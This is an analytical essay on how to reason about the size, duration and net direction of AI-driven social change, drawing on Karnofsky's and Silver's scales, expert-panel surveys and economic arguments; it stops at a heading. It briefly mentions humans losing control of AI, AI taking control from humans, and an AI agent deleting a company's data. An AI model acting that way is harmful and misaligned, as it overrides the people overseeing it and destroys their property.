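# Reasoning about large and lasting social change from AI when its net direction is unknown

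## Size, duration and direction as separate questions

Many philosophers and social scientists hold that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will change society greatly, that the change will last, and that present evidence does not settle whether its benefits will outweigh its harms. A person can accept any of these three claims and reject the others. An economist might expect a severe upheaval in the labour market that is over within twenty years. A sceptic might expect AI to bring a small but permanent benefit, about as important as that of the spreadsheet. An optimist might agree that the change will be large and lasting but think the evidence already shows that it will be good on balance.

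Recent progress has made the question pressing. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that dates from 1859. He found it with Claude, an AI system built by Anthropic (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The AI developer OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had a system able to carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Performance is uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail 75% of complex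 coding tasks on the software that runs the company's models.

### Definitions and notation

Size is how much a change alters society, whether for better or worse. Duration is how long the change continues, or how long it makes a difference, and the two can differ. If a city builds a bridge ten years earlier than it otherwise would have, the bridge may stand for a century, but building it early makes a difference for ten years.

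Direction, which some authors call sign or valence, is whether a change's benefits and harms add up to a net good or a net bad. Nobody can work out that sum without first stating whose benefits and harms count, over what period, and by what standard of value. The choice of period alone can reverse the answer. Suppose a change costs people 2 units of well-being a year for fifty years, while they adjust to it, and then yields 1 unit a year for the next two hundred. The net effect is −100 over the first fifty years, but −100 + 200 = +100 over the full two hundred and fifty. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about this change and still disagree about its direction because they chose different periods.

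Let V be the value of a change, meaning its net effect compared with how things would have gone without it. Nobody knows V in advance, so we take averages over the possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability.

- The expected size of the change is the average of |V|, which ignores whether an outcome is a gain or a loss.
- The expected value of the change is the average of V, in which gains and losses offset each other.
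- The direction of the change is whether V is above or below zero.

Suppose one change will prove to be worth either +100 or −100, with equal chance, and another will prove to be worth either +1 or −1, also with equal chance. Both have an expected value of zero, since ½ × 100 + ½ × (−100) = 0 and ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0. Their expected sizes, ignoring sign, are 100 and 1. Expected value alone therefore doesn't distinguish the two changes, though the first will be a hundred times as large. The expected size is never smaller than the distance of the expected value from zero, and it can be larger without limit, so an expected value of zero does not indicate that a change will be small.

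A change can also be likely to turn out well and still have negative expected value. For example, a change with a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −200 will probably be good, but its expected value is 9 − 20 = −11, because the unlikely loss is so much bigger than the likely gain. People who argue about the direction of change from AI do not always make clear whether they mean that AI will probably be good for us or that it has positive expected value.

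|V| measures how far the net effect is from zero, which can differ from how much society has changed. A change that brings 500 units of benefit and 500 of harm has a V of zero, even though it may have transformed everyone's life. |V| is a good stand-in for size when an outcome is mostly gain or mostly loss, but not when large gains and large losses occur together.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

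AI that would bring about the largest social changes is usually called "transformative AI". Karnofsky (2016) defined the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that was deciding how much attention to give the subject. He compared AI with what he considered the most significant developments in history, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which he believed had brought "fundamental, permanent changes in the nature of civilization". Transformative AI is, roughly, AI that precipitates a transition comparable to either of them or more significant.

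Because that definition leaves much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed one, which an AI system can meet in any of three ways. It may be able to do all the work needed from human scientists to develop another technology that drives such a transition. It may be able to do, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. Or it may be the main driver of the transition, as a sufficiently advanced form of surveillance or autonomous weapon might be.

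Other terms of the time, such as "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence", classify a system by what it can do compared with a human mind. Karnofsky mostly classified systems by their consequences, so a system with few human abilities could qualify if its effects were large enough. Neither version of his definition mentions benefit or harm, and autonomous weapons appear in the same list as automated science. He wrote the post as background for a planned priority on the risks of AI, but he kept those risks out of the definition.

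Readers tended to take the comparison too lightly. In a later note, Open Philanthropy blamed this partly on talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. The note charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change in them after the industrial revolution was far larger than the change from the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. The choice of measures may also mislead. Well-being and empowerment rose after the industrial revolution, so "comparable to the industrial revolution" can sound like praise, although the definition refers only to the size of the change. A footnote distinguishes when a change becomes settled from when people feel it, noting that the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of it had yet to happen.

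Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found this definition and three others too vague, and proposed three grades.

- *Narrowly transformative AI* could bring practically irreversible change mainly within one domain, such as warfare or education. Their historical comparison is the effect of nuclear weapons on war.
- *Transformative AI* could bring practically irreversible change to most important aspects of life and society, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did.
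- *Radically transformative AI* could do the same and also shift the measures of human progress and well-being radically, or reverse trends that people had thought permanent. Only the agricultural and industrial revolutions compare.

These grades depend on two separate components of size. Breadth is the number of areas of life that a change reaches, and extremity is how far it moves them. All three grades also require the change to be practically irreversible, which is a matter of duration. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone count a change as practically irreversible if no group could undo it, however motivated, knowledgeable and well resourced. Electricity meets this condition because so much now depends on it that removing it would very probably cause catastrophic loss of life.

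Because the definition requires irreversibility, a large change that people later undo does not count as transformative at any level. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore leave out racial and gender bias in AI systems, since humanity has shown it can make progress against such bias. That classification may be right, but the people whom a biased system harms in the meantime might call the effect large. Judging size and duration separately makes it possible to describe a change as large but temporary, or as small but lasting. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's example of a small but lasting change is the QWERTY keyboard, which was patented in 1878 and is now almost impossible to replace, but has made very little difference.

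Their grades, like Karnofsky's definition, don't specify whether the change is good or bad. To show the scale of the industrial revolution, they plot both economic output and the capacity to make war. They expect that radically transformative AI could either erase or strengthen the inequalities left by colonialism. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, also separate the questions, calling whether AI will transform society "analytically prior" to whether the transformation will help or harm.

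### Four cases

Past changes fall in quite different places on the three dimensions.

| Change | Size | Duration | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Very large | Some ten thousand years so far | Disputed |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large, mostly in war and diplomacy | Since 1945, with no end in view | Disputed |
| The video cassette recorder | Modest | A few decades | Mildly good |
| Eradication of smallpox | Large in lives, small in how society works | Permanent unless the virus returns | Good |

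A published ranking covers the sizes of three of these. The statistician Nate Silver devised a "Technological Richter Scale", which thezvi quotes at length in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. Silver modelled it on the earthquake scale, where each step up stands for a tenfold increase. He puts agriculture at level 9, among the handful of inventions that changed the course of history, and the video recorder just below level 7, because it disrupted home entertainment and, indirectly, the film industry. Taken literally, these levels make agriculture more than a hundred times as large a change. The scale measures only size, so agriculture's rank does not depend on whether farming was good for people. Farming fed far larger populations and made cities possible, but many archaeologists think it also left early farmers sicker and harder worked than the foragers before them.

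Silver also places nuclear weapons at level 9, though he admits they are an odd case because people protected by a nuclear power may hardly notice them day to day. He ranks them by what they could do, as the first invention with the potential to destroy humanity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use the same weapons as their model of merely narrow transformation, because they count the areas of life affected. Even size, then, has no single agreed measure. Direction is harder still to judge, because it depends on whether the weapons prevented a past war and whether they will be used in a future one. If the fear of nuclear war has prevented a third world war, the weapons have saved millions of lives, but a full-scale nuclear war would kill far more people than that.

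Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. The last natural infection occurred in 1977, and hardly anyone disputes that the world is better without the disease. Its disappearance was enormously valuable, yet governments, markets and families went on working much as before. The reverse case is a change that transforms society but has little net value because its large benefits and large harms cancel out.

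Survey researchers now ask about the size and direction of AI's impact separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked AI experts, "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of prediction) and members of the public to place the AI of 2040 on Silver's scale. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, the rank of electricity, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which Silver reserves for technologies that begin a new epoch for the planet. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the average level was 8.06 for experts, 7.89 for superforecasters and 7.25 for the public. A separate question asked whether AI's overall impact on the United States over the next twenty years would be positive. Although the experts expected the largest change, the superforecasters were the most likely to say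 yes, at 69.8%, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public. This question covers only one country and two decades, so it is much narrower than the question of net effect in the position described above.

The answer to one of these questions can depend on the answer to another. At level 10, Silver gives even odds to a very good and a very bad result, much like the change worth +100 or −100. The blogger thezvi thinks those odds are far too optimistic. He is optimistic about an AI that stops at level 8 but expects disaster from one that reaches level 10, so his view of the direction depends on his view of the size. He also complains that most of the coherent arguments he hears for a good outcome are actually arguments that AI will never reach level 10.

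## How a claim about size differs from a forecast

The claim that AI will change society greatly would be true in many possible futures, while a forecast describes one of them and is wrong if another occurs. The broad claim can therefore be much more probable than any forecast that falls under it.

Suppose exactly one of five possible outcomes will happen, and someone gives each a credence (degree of belief expressed as a probability) of 20%.

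| Outcome | Size | Direction | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cures many diseases, and most people can afford the treatments | Large | Good | 20% |
| AI does most paid work, and people live well on a shared income | Large | Good | 20% |
| A small group uses AI to seize power and keep it | Large | Bad | 20% |
| People lose control of powerful AI systems | Large | Bad | 20% |
| AI remains a minor tool whose benefits and harms roughly cancel | Small | Neutral | 20% |

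Only one of these outcomes can happen, so their probabilities add. Large change has a probability of 4 × 20% = 80%, with 40% for good change and 40% for bad. This person should be fairly confident that AI will change society greatly, but has no view about the direction and would have a four in five chance of losing a bet on any single outcome.

Adding detail to a forecast cannot make it more probable. If a small group has a 20% chance of seizing power with AI, the chance that it does so in Europe before 2035 is at most 20%, and presumably far lower. Readers often find a detailed scenario more believable than a vague one because they can picture it, which is a reason to be careful with vivid stories about the future.

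New evidence can change the likely direction a lot while hardly changing the likely size. If the person in the example learns that AI will not cure many diseases after all, the other four outcomes rise to 25% each. The chance of large change falls only from 80% to 75%, but the chance of good large change falls from 40% to 25%, and the chance of bad large change rises from 40% to 50%.

The broad claim is less secure when the outcomes depend on the same assumption. All four large changes in the table need AI that can do far more than earlier software, at a price people will pay. If progress stopped well short of that, none of the four could happen and the 80% would drop to zero.

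The credences can't come from the arithmetic either. A sceptic could give large change only 20% by dividing small change into four outcomes, counting all large change as a fifth, and giving each the same credence. Neither list is evidence, since anyone can lengthen a list by dividing its items. The case for giving large change most of the credence has to come from history, economics and the technology itself.

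### Making a broad claim testable

Nobody can test a claim that rules out no possible future. Someone who claims only that AI will change society greatly at some point can count either a medical revolution or a war as confirmation, and if neither has happened by 2050, can say the change is still coming. To be testable, the claim needs four things.

- A reference class, meaning the past changes with which to compare it. "As large as electrification" is more definite than "large".
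- A date by which the change should have happened.
- Indicators that anyone can observe, such as output per hour worked or the share of adults with jobs.
- A result, stated in advance, that would count against the claim.

For example, someone might claim that by the end of 2040 AI will have changed the American economy about as much as electricity did. They could count as evidence either growth in output per hour of at least 4% a year for ten years, or a fall of ten percentage points in the share of adults in paid work. If neither has happened by then, the claim was wrong. The claim still covers both good and bad futures, because a fall in paid work could mean leisure or poverty.

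*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts of how AI will affect the US economy. The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends each issue with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following issue. Of the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed.

Indicators can miss important changes, and they can move for reasons unrelated to AI. Someone in 1500 who followed only wages would probably have learned little about the importance of the printing press. In 2040, a pandemic alone could push employment below the threshold.

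### Silver's scale

Silver's Technological Richter Scale, from his book *On the Edge* (2024), is the main attempt to measure the size of such changes. Its lowest level is a half-formed thought in the shower. An invention reaches level 4 when somebody pays for it, and level 5 when it matters within its category, like the leading brand of windscreen wipers. Level 6 is a candidate for technology of the year, level 7 for technology of the decade (credit cards, social media) and level 8 for technology of the century (electricity, cars, the internet). Silver borrowed the tenfold steps from the earthquake scale, along with the idea that higher levels are rarer, so 6s are about ten times as common as 7s.

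No instrument measures an invention's importance the way a seismograph measures ground movement, so people rate inventions by judgment, and their judgments differ. Silver puts the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6. thezvi thinks this is plainly wrong and would put the blockchain at a low 6 at best. He cites an estimate that microwaves have saved people $4.5 trillion worth of time, while all cryptocurrencies together had a market value of about $2 trillion. Each level on the scale is a tenfold step, so a disagreement of one level is large, and this one concerns technologies that already exist.

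In a 2024 chart, Silver added direction as a second dimension. At each level of impact that AI might reach, the chart spreads the possible outcomes from extraordinarily good to very bad, so a reader can consider direction with size held fixed. thezvi accepts the spread at level 9 but finds the one at level 8 too gloomy, because he gives an AI that stops there a better than 70% chance of being extraordinarily good. He and Silver therefore disagree about direction even where they agree on size. thezvi would also move up the line marking the level that Silver thought AI had already passed, because he believed the models of 2024 would reach level 8 once people had learned to use them fully.

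### What the expert panel measured

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice used the scale in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey that began in June 2025. The panel has 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answer the survey. Because the same people answer repeatedly, researchers can see who has changed their mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the wording of questions, the choice of experts and the numbers they see first can all distort expert surveys, and that a repeated panel may deal with some of these problems.

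In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the experts gave levels 8, 9 and 10 by 2040 chances of 35%, 24% and 11%, while superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%. The disjunction argument applies here because the experts gave no single level more than 35%, yet gave level 8 or above a 70% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the experts' total for level 8 or above was 63% in the first wave.

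Among those who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Individually, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The change is clearer in the level each person thought most likely. The share of experts who chose level 8 grew from 38% to 53%, and the superforecasters' most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8.

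If the steps are tenfold, an average level of about 8 greatly understates the expected size. If a level-8 change counts as 1 unit, a level-9 change counts as 10 and a level-10 change as 100. The experts' probabilities then give an expected size of 0.35 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.11 × 100 = 13.75 units, slightly more than a level-9 change. The remaining 30%, at level 7 and below, adds almost nothing, and four fifths of the total comes from the 11% chance of level 10. This result depends heavily on the steps being tenfold, but the survey described the scale to panellists only as "roughly logarithmic".

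It is not entirely clear what the panellists thought they were measuring. The question, which Murphy and colleagues reprint, was how likely AI was to reach each level of "net impact on human society". "Net" usually means benefits minus harms, but the descriptions of the levels rank importance. A level-8 technology is "broadly disruptive in society", a level-10 event "alters the fate of the planet", and no level is negative. Silver himself counts AI taking control from humans as a 10.

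A panellist who expected AI to kill everyone would choose level 10 if the scale ranks importance, but would find no suitable level if it ranks benefits minus harms. One who expected enormous benefits and equally enormous harms might choose 9 if the scale ranks importance, and 5, the lowest level offered, if it ranks benefits minus harms. Most panellists probably ranked importance, since the examples suggest that reading. Their answers are therefore reasonable evidence of how large a change they expect, but no evidence of whether they expect it to be good or bad overall.

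The question also meets only half of the conditions for a testable claim. It has a reference class and a date, but no observable indicators and no result that would prove an answer wrong. The survey designers called the question "inherently subjective", said they would never score it, and offered $200 prizes for thoughtful explanations instead.

### Combining size with direction

In answer to a separate question in the eighth wave, 57.5% of experts said they expected AI's impact on the United States to be positive. Multiplying this figure by the experts' 70% chance of large change does not give a 40% chance of a large, good change, because the 70% is an average probability and the 57.5% is a share of people. For example, if 57.5% of experts each gave a positive outcome a 55% chance and the rest gave it 10%, most experts would answer "positive", but the average probability of a positive outcome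 would be only 0.575 × 55% + 0.425 × 10% ≈ 36%.

The two questions also cover different places and periods. One concerns human society at the end of 2040, and the other concerns the United States up to about 2046. AI could benefit the United States at the expense of everyone else, or have good effects for twenty years and bad ones after that.

To combine size and direction properly, the panel needed to give the chance of a good outcome at each level, as Silver's chart does. Two people could both accept the experts' probabilities for levels 8, 9 and 10 and still disagree about which direction is likelier. The first might give a good outcome an 80% chance at level 8, 60% at level 9 and 50% at level 10. The probability of large good change is then 0.35 × 80% + 0.24 × 60% + 0.11 × 50% ≈ 48%, and that of large bad change is 22%. The second might give 60%, 40% and 20%, which makes large good change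 33% likely and large bad change 37% likely.

Together, the two questions show that hopes about AI don't simply rise with the amount of change people expect. Superforecasters expected slightly less change than the experts and were more hopeful, but the public expected the least change and was the least hopeful.

The overall verdicts also combine expected gains in some parts of life with expected losses in others. In the eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute found that 72.7% of experts expected AI to make people better at solving problems, while 68.4% expected it to make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes a similar pattern in a later wave, in which panellists thought rapid progress could add ten years to life expectancy without making people happier. An expert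 who answers "positive" overall has already decided how to weigh such gains against such losses.

### A disputed question about rapid progress

Another LEAP question shows how easy it is to mistake people's predictions of what others will say for their own beliefs. It presented slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid one, AI systems compete with the best human minds and compress years of research into days, weeks or months. The panel's first report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. But panellists had been asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress up to then. The blogger titotal explained the mistake in detail after another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, spotted it.

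Three different questions were in play:

1. How likely is rapid progress?
2. How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer?
3. What share of the panel will answer "rapid"?

In titotal's example, someone thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. They also think the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress has been rapid, and a 20% chance if it has not. Their probability that the panel will choose "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%, well above the 23% they give to rapid progress itself.

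The third question requires a guess about a number of people, and the best guess depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the same person expects 80 of every 100 panellists to choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 10 otherwise. If the score penalises the square of the error, the best answer is the average, 0.23 × 80 + 0.77 × 10 ≈ 26. If it penalises the size of the error, the best answer is 10, the more likely result. LEAP used squared errors. Few respondents probably worked this out during a long survey, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading the question. Nobody can tell which question each person answered, so the 23% is weak evidence of what experts believed about AI.

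The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording but defended the design. Only the question about the panel's votes lets researchers check who predicted well, because anyone can count the votes, while people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, added that its main findings rest on many other questions. titotal accepted both points and proposed asking people for their own probability and, separately, for a prediction about the panel. That seems the right remedy, since the first question reveals what people believe and answers to the second can be scored.

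Bouchard's further objection matters more for claims about size. Even the "slow" scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, though slowly and with some human help. Respondents who expected less still had to choose "slow" as the closest match. Without an option for very small change, a survey can overstate how much its respondents agree that change will be large.

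### Whether missed forecasts count for or against a large change

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, has checked how forecasts made in the previous eighteen months turned out. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were a little too optimistic.

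Todd's forecasts were among the bolder ones, and some still fell far short. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they reached $100 billion in July.

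The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. Todd points to a September 2026 solution by OpenAI's AI to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations. In November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis.

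Forecasters did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for several tests with the results at the end of 2025. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

These misses give some support to the claim of large change, because most of the serious errors were in the same direction and most of the ways AI could transform society depend on more capable AI. But the forecasts were mostly about what AI systems can do. Todd also notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Large social change requires such effects, or comparable ones in politics, war or culture, and a score on a mathematics test is only indirect evidence that they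 are coming.

Someone might use Bayes' rule to weigh the two kinds of evidence, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a person starts with a 60% credence (odds of 3 to 2) that AI will bring large change by 2045. They judge that faster progress than forecasters expected is twice as likely if large change is coming as if it is not, so seeing such progress doubles the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. The absence of large economic effects by late 2026 lowers this only slightly, because most people who expect large change by 2045 did not expect it to show in the figures so soon. If this absence is 90% likely if large change is coming and certain if it is not, the odds fall to 2.7 to 1, or 73%.

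The same absence in 2040 would be much stronger evidence against large change by 2045. Such change should have left clear traces by then, so the person might put the chance of finding none at 20% if the change is still coming and 95% if it is not. If they again start from 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, the odds would fall to 3 × 0.20 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.63 to 1, a credence of about 39%. Anyone who treats fast progress as support for large change must be willing to lower their credence in this way if the economic effects do not arrive.

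Whether missed forecasts support a claim of large change depends on the direction of the errors and on whether the forecasts were about something that large change depends on. A poor record alone shows only that the future is hard to predict. If forecasters had expected far too much of AI, their record would have been just as poor, but it would have been evidence against large change. Even when missed forecasts do support the claim, they are mainly evidence about the size and speed of change. The Navier–Stokes solution came nearly three decades before the researchers' median estimate, but it gives little indication of whether the coming changes will be good or bad.

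## Arguments that AI will change society greatly

The main arguments for a large change are that AI resembles technologies such as steam power and electricity, that it can replace human labour, and that competition gives people a reason to adopt it even if they would rather not.

### AI as a general-purpose technology

In a 1995 article, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg analysed what they called general-purpose technologies. Such a technology is used across the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions. The electric motor, for example, saved factories some energy, but it also let engineers design new machines and new kinds of factory. The argument about AI has two premises.

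1. General-purpose technologies have usually brought broad economic, military and political change.
2. AI is becoming a general-purpose technology.

If general-purpose technologies tend to bring broad change, and AI is one of them, then AI will probably bring broad change too. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, defends both premises, using electricity and the digital computer as examples. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, list sixteen general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to the internet, and nearly all of them changed society greatly. But historians draw up such lists in hindsight, and would probably leave out a technology that looked general-purpose in its early years and then disappointed. The lists may therefore overstate how reliably general-purpose technologies bring broad change.

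On the second premise, Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) meets the three conditions. They think it is also a "method of invention", like the microscope, which made research more efficient. This affects how large the change could be, because an invention like the light bulb raises productivity while people are installing it, and then growth returns to its old rate. Suppose the light bulb adds 10% to output per hour over ten years and nothing afterwards, while the microscope permanently raises yearly growth from 2% to 2.5%. The microscope would have added only about 5% after ten years, but about 28% after fifty.

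The main objection is that earlier general-purpose technologies changed society slowly and unevenly, as Garfinkel himself stresses. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, found that steam, electricity and information technology all had big effects on productivity, but only after a lag, which was long for steam and electricity. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, explains that steam did little for British productivity before 1830 because the industries that first used it were a small part of the economy. A machine that cuts costs by a quarter saves the whole economy 1% if the industries using it produce 4% of output, and 10% once it has spread to industries that produce 40%.

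Electricity, by contrast, was slow because factories had to be reorganised around it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) describes how factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and changed nothing else, which achieved little. The gains came when they rebuilt factories so that power went wherever a machine needed it. That took about forty years and required new ways of training and hiring workers and new labour laws. Computers spread faster, but in their early decades the economist Robert Solow could still joke that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

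This objection counts more against a quick change than a large one, since steam and electricity did eventually transform society. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from the American think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, challenges the size of the change more directly by presenting AI as one more step in the long expansion of digital technology. The economist Carlota Perez (2024) similarly distinguishes a revolutionary technology, which she thinks AI almost certainly is, from a technological revolution. If AI is a late stage of the computer revolution, part of the change that people credit to AI is due to computing. That would reduce AI's share of the change but not the total change ahead.

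### Replacing human labour

Electricity and computers made workers more productive, but employers still needed the workers. AI may be different.

1. Growth in output and knowledge depends on human labour, and the supply of workers and researchers rises slowly.
2. AI will be able to do most of that labour, including research.
3. People can build computers and copy software far faster than they can raise and train workers.

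Growth could therefore become much faster than it has ever been. Garfinkel thinks that AI able to replace people in most kinds of work would probably bring change comparable only to the Neolithic and industrial revolutions. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky focuses on what he calls PASTA, AI systems that could automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Such systems could help design better AI, which would do still more research. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that this could compress a century of technological progress into a few years.

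However, research has been getting harder. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every thirteen years, so research effort must double in that time to keep progress steady. A single tenfold increase in effort from AI would offset a little over three halvings, or about 43 years of decline. That figure is probably too high. If research gets harder because scientists have already made the easy discoveries, faster research will use up the remaining easy ones sooner.

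The more serious objection is that the slowest remaining tasks limit how fast the whole job gets done. If AI takes over a share p of a job and does that share s times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before, the whole job gets done 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast.

| Share of the job that AI does | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.4 | 1.5 |
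| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| All of it | 10 | No limit |

Narayanan estimates that writing and correcting code was only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing it, maintaining it and taking responsibility for it. If he is right, even instantaneous coding would make software projects only one and a half times as fast. In medicine, clinical trials often need thousands of patients and take ten to fifteen years, even if a computer finds the drug quickly. Much of the economy also involves physical work. Kishtainy's examples of work that machines would have to take over include cutting hair and soothing crying toddlers. He reports that the economist William Nordhaus tested the conditions for runaway growth and found that most were far from being met.

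The table also shows that the objection weakens as AI does more of a job. Moving from 90% of the job to 99% raises the limit from 10 to 100, and at 100% the limit disappears. AI might also shorten the slow tasks, for instance by choosing drugs that are more likely to pass their trials. The argument for extremely fast growth therefore depends on AI taking over nearly all work, including physical work done by robots. If AI takes over only half of all work, the change could still be large, but it would be limited.

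### Competition

Fisher and Severini trace the competition argument to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer. In a 1993 paper, Vinge added competition to his earlier reasons for expecting machines to surpass people. He thought people had so much to gain from building such machines first that they would stop at nothing to do it.

1. Whoever adopts AI gains an advantage over whoever does not.
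2. Nobody can rely on rivals to hold back.
3. Each firm or country will therefore adopt AI, even if all of them would prefer that none did.

The table gives one firm's profits, in invented units, when it has a single rival in the same position.

| | Rival holds back | Rival adopts AI |
|---|---|---|
| Firm holds back | 3 | 1 |
| Firm adopts AI | 4 | 2 |

The firm earns one unit more by adopting, whatever the rival does. Both firms therefore adopt and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if neither had adopted. Countries may face a similar choice. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, lists AI's importance to national security as one of the features that could make its impact different from that of earlier automation.

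The first premise is the weak point, because adopting early may bring no advantage. Narayanan says that many companies that rushed to automate their work with AI agents are discovering limits, costs and legal liabilities, as when an agent deletes a company's data. If such failures lower each adopter's payoff by 2 units, the bottom row of the table becomes 2 and 0, and holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does. Narayanan rejects the race between countries on similar grounds, arguing that no single laboratory advance will release AI's economic benefits, so the country that gets there first gains much less than people suppose. Governments can also change the payoffs through laws and treaties.

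Even where the premise holds, competition explains only why people adopt AI. Rival shops also copy each other's loyalty cards, which hardly changes society. The competition argument must be combined with one of the other two arguments to show how much AI will change society. It does give a reason to think that reluctance alone will not stop a powerful technology from spreading.

### How much proof the claim needs

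Many people find these conclusions too strange to take seriously without overwhelming evidence. In 2021 Karnofsky tried to work out how much evidence they should demand. He estimated the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. If it came, he saw at least a 50% chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events, and if that happened, at least a 50% chance that whatever replaced them could found a stable civilisation across the galaxy. With transformative AI arriving by 2100, his estimates imply a chance of at least about 17% for the whole sequence (⅔ × ½ × ½).

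Karnofsky thinks the feeling of strangeness usually rests on a simple comparison that makes the claim look improbable. For example, only one century can be the most important. He suggests that a given century might reasonably have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one in which a galactic civilisation begins. Raising that to 15% would take evidence about 175 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. That is a lot of evidence to require, but he argues that this century is visibly unusual. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history.

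Another comparison uses only the record of failure so far. By a rule from the mathematician Laplace, if people have tried something for n years without success, the chance that they fail for the next m years is (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1). AI research began in 1956, so by 2021 people had failed to build human-level AI for 65 years. By this rule, the chance of success by 2036 was 1 − 66/81 ≈ 19%. A more careful report that Karnofsky cites put the chance at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Those figures are lower than his own, but closing the gap would not take extraordinary evidence.

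Karnofsky finds economic growth a harder objection to answer, and admits that it makes him sceptical of transformative AI before 2036. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two hundred years, while automated research might imply growth of 100% a year or more. He replies that growth accelerated over most of earlier history, and that one projection of the longer trend reaches growth above 30% a year between 2043 and 2065. Another report he cites found both explosive growth and stagnation plausible. Open Philanthropy, which he helped to run at the time, produced most of these studies.

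Karnofsky's comparisons show that nobody should dismiss the claim before looking at the evidence. They give weaker support to the idea of large social change, because the record of failure is about when people will build a certain kind of machine, which is a separate question from what effects that machine would have.

### AI as normal technology

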